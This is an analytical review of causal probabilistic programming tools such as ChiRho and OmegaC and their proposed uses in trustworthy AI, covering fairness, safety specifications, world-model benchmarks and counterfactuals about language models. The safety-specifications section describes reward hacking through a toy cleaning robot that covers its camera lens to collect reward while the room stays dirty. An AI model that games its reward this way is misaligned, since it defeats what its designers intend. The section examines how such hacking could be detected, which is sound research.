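Even with the right causal assumptions, a large model can give a poor estimate from limited data. Estimating the effect of a treatment might require modelling hundreds of background variables, and a model that fits the data well overall may still estimate that effect poorly.

Statisticians correct for this with influence functions, which measure how much the estimate would change if the fitted distribution shifted slightly towards a given data point. The analyst fits the model on half the data, averages the influence function over the other half, and adds the result to the estimate. Deriving an influence function by hand is hard enough that whole papers have dealt with single cases.

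Agrawal, Witty and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Efficient Estimation using Monte Carlo Efficient Influence Functions*, automated the step and implemented it in ChiRho. For a model with parameters φ and a target quantity ψ, the influence of a data point x is

```
influence(x) = (gradient of ψ)ᵀ × I⁻¹ × (gradient of log p(x))
```

where both gradients are with respect to φ, and I is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely data can pin down the parameters. The formula is decades old. The new method approximates it with samples from the model and gradients that Pyro can already compute. Agrawal and colleagues prove that with p parameters and M samples, the error shrinks in proportion to √(p log p / M).

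They tested the method on simulated data with 200 background variables and only 500 training points. Estimates using the automatic influence functions nearly matched those using hand-derived ones, and the best correction improved on the uncorrected estimate by over 30%. They also used the method to choose the least risky mix of 25 assets, a problem for which they knew of no existing correction. The error in the asset weights fell from 0.14 to 0.08. These results are the best quantitative evidence for any part of ChiRho, but they concern statistical error, and the method would still estimate the wrong quantity, though more precisely, if the causal graph were wrong.

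### Explaining an epidemic

ChiRho also has a module for systems that change continuously over time, and another that searches for the causes of a particular event. Basis' *Causal Explanations in Models with Continuous Random Variables* combines the two.

The search draws on the work of Joseph Halpern and Pearl on actual causality, the question of what caused a specific outcome. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. As with the two riflemen, her throw is not a but-for cause, because Billy's stone would have broken the bottle anyway. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition sets three conditions for a cause:

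- The cause and the outcome both happened.
- Changing the cause would have prevented the outcome, if some set of other variables (possibly none) had kept their actual values.
- No smaller part of the cause meets the second condition.

Billy's stone did not actually hit the bottle. If that stays fixed, the bottle would survive without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause.

In the epidemic example, a government imposes a lockdown and a mask mandate. It wants to keep the overshoot, the share of the population infected after the peak, below 24%. The lockdown cuts transmission by 60%. Masks alone would cut it by 45%, but during a lockdown they add only 10 percentage points because people meet less. Slower spread can raise the overshoot even while it reduces total infections, because the epidemic peaks when more people are still susceptible. The probability that the overshoot exceeds 24% is about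 0.05 with neither policy, about 0.7 with both, and higher still with either one alone.

Removing only one policy therefore tends to make things worse, and but-for analysis identifies only the two policies together as a cause. ChiRho's `SearchForExplanation` runs three worlds at once: the actual one, one in which it removes the suspected causes, and one in which it imposes them. It looks for cases where the overshoot is acceptable in the second world and too high in the third, while randomly choosing other variables to hold at their actual values. The search therefore scores outcomes in the intervened worlds as well as the actual one. The OmegaC paper had presented support for this kind of query as a strength of OmegaC's design.

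Removing the lockdown scores 0.29, removing both policies scores 0.24, and removing only the masks scores almost 0. Basis then computes a "degree of responsibility" of 0.27 for the lockdown and 0.12 for the masks. These two numbers also reflect how often the search tried each combination, so they are not probabilities that a policy caused the overshoot. The 0.12 for masks comes entirely from cases where the search also removed the lockdown.

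The conclusion that the lockdown is to blame depends on holding the masks' effectiveness at 10 points after the lockdown is removed. If their effectiveness rose to 45% instead, as the model predicts, the overshoot would usually still be too high. A user has to decide which variables the search may hold fixed, and that decision can change which policy is to blame.

### A typed version and a faster rival

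ChiRho's causal operations are closely tied to PyTorch's arrays and Pyro's handlers, which makes it hard to tell which parts are essential. Wang and colleagues, including Bingham and John Feser of Basis, rebuilt the core in Haskell, a language that checks the type of every expression before a program runs. Their version reproduces the car example's result of 9/14 and includes a translation of ChiRho's tutorial.

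In the Haskell library, the modeler declares each place where someone may intervene, and the declaration becomes part of the model's type. An ordinary probabilistic program can hide everything except the distribution it produces, but a causal program has to expose more because two programs with the same distribution can respond differently to an intervention. The declarations expose only what an intervention needs, but the modeler has to anticipate where people will want to intervene, as in OmegaC's glucose study.

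In *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, Habib, Belle and He (2026) try to avoid the second world altogether. ProbLog is a language of logical rules and facts with probabilities. Their method deletes the rules that define the intervened variable and puts its new value into every rule that used it. On randomly generated graphs, this took about 65% as long as a full twin network. They did not compare it with ChiRho, which already avoids copying the unaffected parts of a model.

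This saving can make the method's answers wrong, because the method applies the evidence to the program after the intervention, the same mistake as in the early forest example. For the car that failed to start, it would put fuel in the tank and then require that the car still not start, so the probability of starting would be 0 instead of 9/14. Habib and colleagues state a theorem that their method gives the correct counterfactual probabilities, but the car is a counterexample to the procedure they describe. Their experiments compared running times, not answers. The method is sound when the evidence concerns only things the intervention cannot change.

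### Releases and use

Basis still describes ChiRho as an experimental language. Version 0.3.0 was uploaded in April 2025 or later, judging by the version of Python used. On 1 May 2025, the date of the last recorded change, the repository had 203 stars, 12 forks and 79 open issues. A later, undated copy of Basis' GitHub page lists 270 stars and 19 forks.

Most published interest in ChiRho from outside Basis comes from researchers who design similar tools. Román cites ChiRho and OmegaC as existing implementations of causal programming, and Hoyt and colleagues point to ChiRho's influence functions as a way to estimate the formulas that Y0 derives. None of them reports using ChiRho to answer a scientific or policy question.

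## The case for causal reasoning in trustworthy AI, 2022 to 2026

Tavares and his colleagues hope causal languages will also make AI systems easier to trust. Basis aims to understand and build intelligence, and to help society solve problems that are now intractable. In *Basis*, a talk on the institute's research, Gopinathan (2026) described current machine-learning techniques as powerful but "often ad-hoc, opaque and hard to analyse". In a 2022 talk, Tavares presented a long-term alternative, a "universal reasoning machine" that could express any kind of knowledge and automate any kind of inference.

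On fairness, Tavares has spoken for himself. The arguments about safety and about learning come from work he shares with others.

### Counterfactual fairness

Tavares told the Columbia University Data Science Institute in 2022 that he wanted to build systems that could assess and create counterfactually fair models for decisions such as job applications and financial assistance. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, for example a different race or sex. Matt Kusner and colleagues gave the definition in 2017:

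```
P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a)  =  P(Ŷ_a′ = y | X = x, A = a)
```

Here A is the person's group, X is everything else the decision-maker observes, and Ŷ_a′ is the decision the person would have received if A had been a′. The equality must hold for every decision y and every alternative group a′.

Suppose a firm hires everyone who scores at least 70 on a test. Applicants from group B score 10 points lower than equally able applicants from group A, because their schools did not prepare them for such tests. One applicant from group B scores 65. Her ability must be 75, so in group A she would have scored 75 and got the job. The rule is therefore unfair, even though it ignores the applicant's group. Adding 10 points to every group B score would make the rule fair, but the firm would then have to take group into account.

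Now suppose that group has no effect on scores. The firm advertised more widely to group B, so applicants from that group are on average 10 points less able. This model can produce the same scores, but in it the applicant would have scored 65 in either group. The original rule is then fair, and the 10-point correction would make it unfair. The firm cannot tell from its records of groups and scores which model is right.

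The same difficulty arises with real data. In COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, Black defendants were more likely to be labelled high-risk. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* that a causal model might trace part of this gap to over-policing of Black neighbourhoods, and that adjusting for it could make the predictions both fairer and more accurate. But the size of the adjustment depends on how much of the gap the modeller attributes to policing.

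A causal language at least makes this disagreement visible. The firm would have to write down that membership of group B lowers a score by 10, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could change that line and rerun the program. People could then argue about the assumption that matters, although the program gives no evidence about who is right. Tavares called building models that reflect the causal relationships in data one of the most challenging parts of his work. His remarks describe an aim, and none of the OmegaC paper's case studies tests a decision for fairness.

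### Safety specifications as programs

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways neuroscience could make AI safer. Six of the roadmap's 15 authors are credited with its fifth section: Tavares, Bingham, Emily Mackevicius and Karen Schroeder of Basis, Julian Jara-Ettinger of Yale, and Marcelo Mattar of New York University. The section is about cognitive architectures, which are formal theories of how a mind represents the world, learns and makes decisions.

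Part of the section concerns assurance, the ability to verify that an AI system works as intended. The argument has four steps:

1. Engineers cannot reliably build or verify a safe system without a formal, executable definition of "safe".
2. They can write the tasks an AI system faces as programs, which relate its sensors and actions to the outside world.
3. Structural causal models, counterfactuals and influence diagrams supply the building blocks for these programs. The section cites OmegaC as a prototype of a language that has some of them.
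4. Each building block reduces to probabilistic inference, so one general method could answer many different safety questions.

An influence diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the utility it tries to maximise. The six authors say that such diagrams can represent reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. They don't work through a case, but a simple one is a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera shows a tidy room:

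```
tidy   = (action == "clean") and flip(0.9)   # what the owner wants
camera = (action == "cover lens") or tidy    # a covered lens reads as tidy
reward = camera                              # what the robot maximises
```

In the diagram, `action` is the decision, `reward` is the utility, and `tidy` and `camera` are ordinary variables. Cleaning earns an average reward of 0.9, while covering the lens always earns 1, so the robot covers the lens and the room stays dirty. The designer can detect the problem by intervening to set `tidy` to false and then comparing the actions. Covering the lens still raises the reward from 0 to 1, so some path from the action to the reward must bypass the room. Putting the lens out of the robot's reach removes that path and makes cleaning the best action.

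The check works here because the programmer already knew the robot could cover the lens. If the programmer had left that out of the second line, the check would have found nothing wrong. This is a serious limit on the third step, because the most worrying cases of reward hacking are those nobody anticipated.

The first step is also hard. The six authors want AI systems to share basic human assumptions, such as that objects persist when out of sight, but they concede that specifying these formally has proved "frustratingly difficult" beyond small prototypes. They propose to collect data on how people perform a wide range of tasks and train a large model to predict their behaviour. A second model would translate the behaviour into readable probabilistic programs, and a third would run inference on those programs. But a network trained on human behaviour is not a formal specification, and somebody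 would still have to check that the programs describe the behaviour correctly.

They also expect that engineers could verify each part of a cognitive architecture separately. But the cleaning robot's fault lies in how its parts combine. Every part works as designed, since the camera records what is in front of it and the planner finds the highest reward.

In the fourth step, inference is only approximate for most realistic programs. If a dangerous failure happens once in a million runs, a method that draws 1,000 ordinary samples will almost certainly miss it.

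The section lists three difficulties: the data would be expensive to collect, training would need a lot of computing power, and the programming language would take about as much engineering as PyTorch. It offers as reassurance that these risks are mostly independent. However, the plan needs all three parts to succeed, and if each had a 70% chance, the plan would have only a 34% chance. The plan is still a research proposal, and the section reports no working system.

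### Learning by experiment

An AI system that relies on a causal model needs a way to acquire one. According to the notes in tkukurin's *Learning salon* (2021), Tavares gave the example of Galileo in a 2021 talk. Galileo's reasoning about the Moon could be a program that supposes either a perfect sphere or a rugged surface, renders an image of each, and compares the images with the view through the telescope. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *How Machines Learn to Ignore the Noise* (2025), a podcast interview, Tavares and the computer scientist Kevin Ellis argued that AI should learn from small amounts of information by actively trying things out. Tavares also leads Basis' *Emulating intuitive scientific discovery*, a project to build systems that work out how simulated devices behave.

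Basis's test of this ability is AutumnBench, which Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, presented at ICML in 2026. Tavares was the senior advisor among 11 authors. The benchmark has 43 small grid worlds, each with hidden rules. Some resemble simple video games, and others simulate things like plant growth. A player first explores a world for as long as they like, with no goal or score, and can reset it at any time. They then face one of three tests:

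- **Hidden squares:** watch a sequence with part of the grid covered and choose the correct final picture from six options.
- **Rule change:** play a version in which a rule changes partway through, and say when it changed.
- **Planning:** bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and reported a human score of 90.2%. The models did much worse:

| Model | Overall | Hidden squares | Rule change | Planning |
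|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |

Random guessing would score about 17% on hidden squares, so the weakest model barely beat chance.

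The human figure is generous because it is the 80th-percentile score among the twenty people who attempted each problem, which Warrier and colleagues chose to represent an engaged participant. On a pass-or-fail problem, this gives humans full marks even if only about a quarter of them succeed. Each model had a single attempt and read the grid as lists of colour names, whereas people saw a moving picture.

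The models tested are also old now. Claude Opus 4.6, which Warrier and colleagues added to check whether newer models had caught up, dates from early 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The human lead on such tests can shrink quickly. The 2024 roadmap cited ARC, a set of grid puzzles with hidden rules, as a test that language models had not solved at human level, but in December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the original ARC with a large computing budget.

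The players' behavior is more informative than the size of the gap. People often reset a world and replayed their moves with a small variation, as a scientist changes one condition at a time. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Models also tended to keep the rules they had inferred while exploring, even when they detected that the test contradicted those rules. Opus 4.6 improved greatly on planning but scored slightly below o3 at detecting rule changes, which requires comparing what happened with what the old rules would have produced.

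Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the true rules of every world. It still did significantly worse than people on all three tests, so even a perfect causal model is not enough without good inference and planning. AutumnBench scores only behaviour, so it cannot show whether an agent that learns readable programs is easier to trust than one that learns something opaque.

### Do robust agents learn causal models anyway?

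A special language for writing causal models may be unnecessary if capable AI systems learn such models by themselves. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem that supports this objection. They consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment with a fixed causal structure. An intervention on its variables, or a random choice between several interventions, then changes the environment, and the agent knows what the change was. If the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions alone determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its utility, except in some cases with finely tuned probabilities.

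The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its prediction. Suppose a medical AI predicts whether a patient has a fever and scores a point for each correct answer. An experimenter infects a fraction q of patients and gives the rest a drug that always prevents fever. The AI is given q but no information about individual patients. If infection causes fever with probability p, a patient has a fever with probability q × p. The AI should switch from predicting "no fever" to "fever" when this passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Other mixtures of interventions reveal the other probabilities and the directions of the arrows in the causal graph.

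Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. If the agent's performance is always within a small amount δ of the best possible, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered model. They prove the converse too, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

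The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including those they cannot observe. It also requires that an agent's decisions affect its utility directly, not by changing the environment. This second condition excludes the cleaning robot and most other agents that act in the world, but Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the approach to agents that pursue goals over many steps, and proposes recovering their world models to debug their behaviour. But it also proves that an agent that looks only one step ahead can act optimally without learning how its actions change the world.

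The experimenter recovered p from the AI's predictions without looking inside it. Richens and Everitt can therefore answer a common reply to the objection, that nobody can inspect a model inside a neural network. In principle, engineers could extract a readable causal model from any sufficiently robust agent. In practice, they would need to test the agent under a very large number of carefully chosen interventions, and Richens and Everitt demonstrated their method only on simulated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

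The recovered model can be used to predict the effects of interventions, but as the drug trial showed, those predictions do not determine the answers to counterfactual questions. Richens and Everitt suggest that the causal models robust agents learn could support methods for fairness, but their theorem does not provide the equations that counterfactual fairness requires. Someone still has to choose those equations, and can write them in a language like OmegaC.

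### Counterfactuals about language models

Engineers already know most of the equations that describe an AI system itself. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) asked in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* what a language model would have written if someone had modified the model first.

A language model gives every possible next word a score, then picks a word at random, favouring high scores. One way to do this is to add a random number to each score and choose the word with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and are the exogenous noise. Ravfogel and colleagues followed Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction. They inferred noise that could have produced a sentence from the original model, modified the model, and used the same noise to generate a new sentence from it.

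The researchers used this to look for side effects of modifying language models. One modification edited GPT2-XL, an older language model, to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Others steered a model towards honesty, altered how it represented gender, or trained it to follow instructions. The researchers had the original models continue the openings of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, which mostly had nothing to do with the modifications. A precise modification should leave almost all of this text unchanged, but even the factual edits, which were the most precise, changed it by about 10–15%. This figure overstates the direct effect, because changing one word can change the rest of the sentence.

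The Louvre edit was also unreliable in sentences about the Louvre itself. Of 75 sentences that had put the museum in Paris, the edited model moved it to Rome in 54.6% and left it in Paris in the rest. In one case it also changed the founding date from 1308 to 1108 and credited the founding to a pope.

These answers depend on the choice of noise. Suppose the original model writes "Paris" with probability 0.8 and "Rome" otherwise, and the edit lowers the probability of "Paris" to 0.3. If the original wrote "Paris", Gumbel noise gives a probability of 0.375 (0.3/0.8) that the edited model would also have written it. Another way of drawing the words gives 0.125, even though each model's probabilities are the same. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot show which choice is correct, and defend theirs because it is simple and has long been used in models of human decision-making.

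*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same method to produce altered versions of student writing, and cites work that uses Gumbel noise to analyse bias in language models. These uses support Tavares's view that counterfactual questions can reveal things about AI systems that ordinary tests would miss. But the side-effect study did not need a causal programming language, because the language model already supplied the equations and the researchers only had to make the noise explicit.

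### When trustworthy AI needs causality

*Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for causal methods, arguing that each goal of trustworthy AI requires a system's behaviour to stay the same under certain changes. Fairness requires this when a person's group changes, privacy when one person's data leaves the training set, and robustness when the system moves to a new setting. Statistical methods may be enough for a single goal. When a system must meet several at once and stay accurate, its designers need to know which relationships to keep and which to remove, and they generally cannot learn this from observational data.

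Binkyte and colleagues illustrate the argument with simulated hospital patients. A model predicts who will be readmitted, and age affects readmission both directly and through laboratory results and type of insurance. They treat only the path through laboratory results as legitimate. A standard fairness method, which does not distinguish between the paths, weakened all the effects of age and considerably reduced accuracy. A method that used the causal graph removed only the unwanted paths and did best on fairness, privacy and explainability.

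This is weak evidence that causality is necessary. The researchers designed the simulation to show the conflict and gave the method the correct graph. They also decided which effects of age were acceptable, a value judgment that cannot be derived from a causal model. Another method, which used only partial causal knowledge but was trained on data from several hospitals, did better than the full-graph method at a new hospital.

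Binkyte and colleagues recommend explicit causal models for high-stakes decisions in which people need to inspect and justify each assumption. Hiring, a good example, is close to what Tavares described in 2022. They consider a complete causal graph impractical for large language models, where causal assumptions usually enter indirectly, through the choice of training data and objectives. Even in smaller systems, a mistaken graph can make a model ignore a relationship it should use or keep one it should remove.
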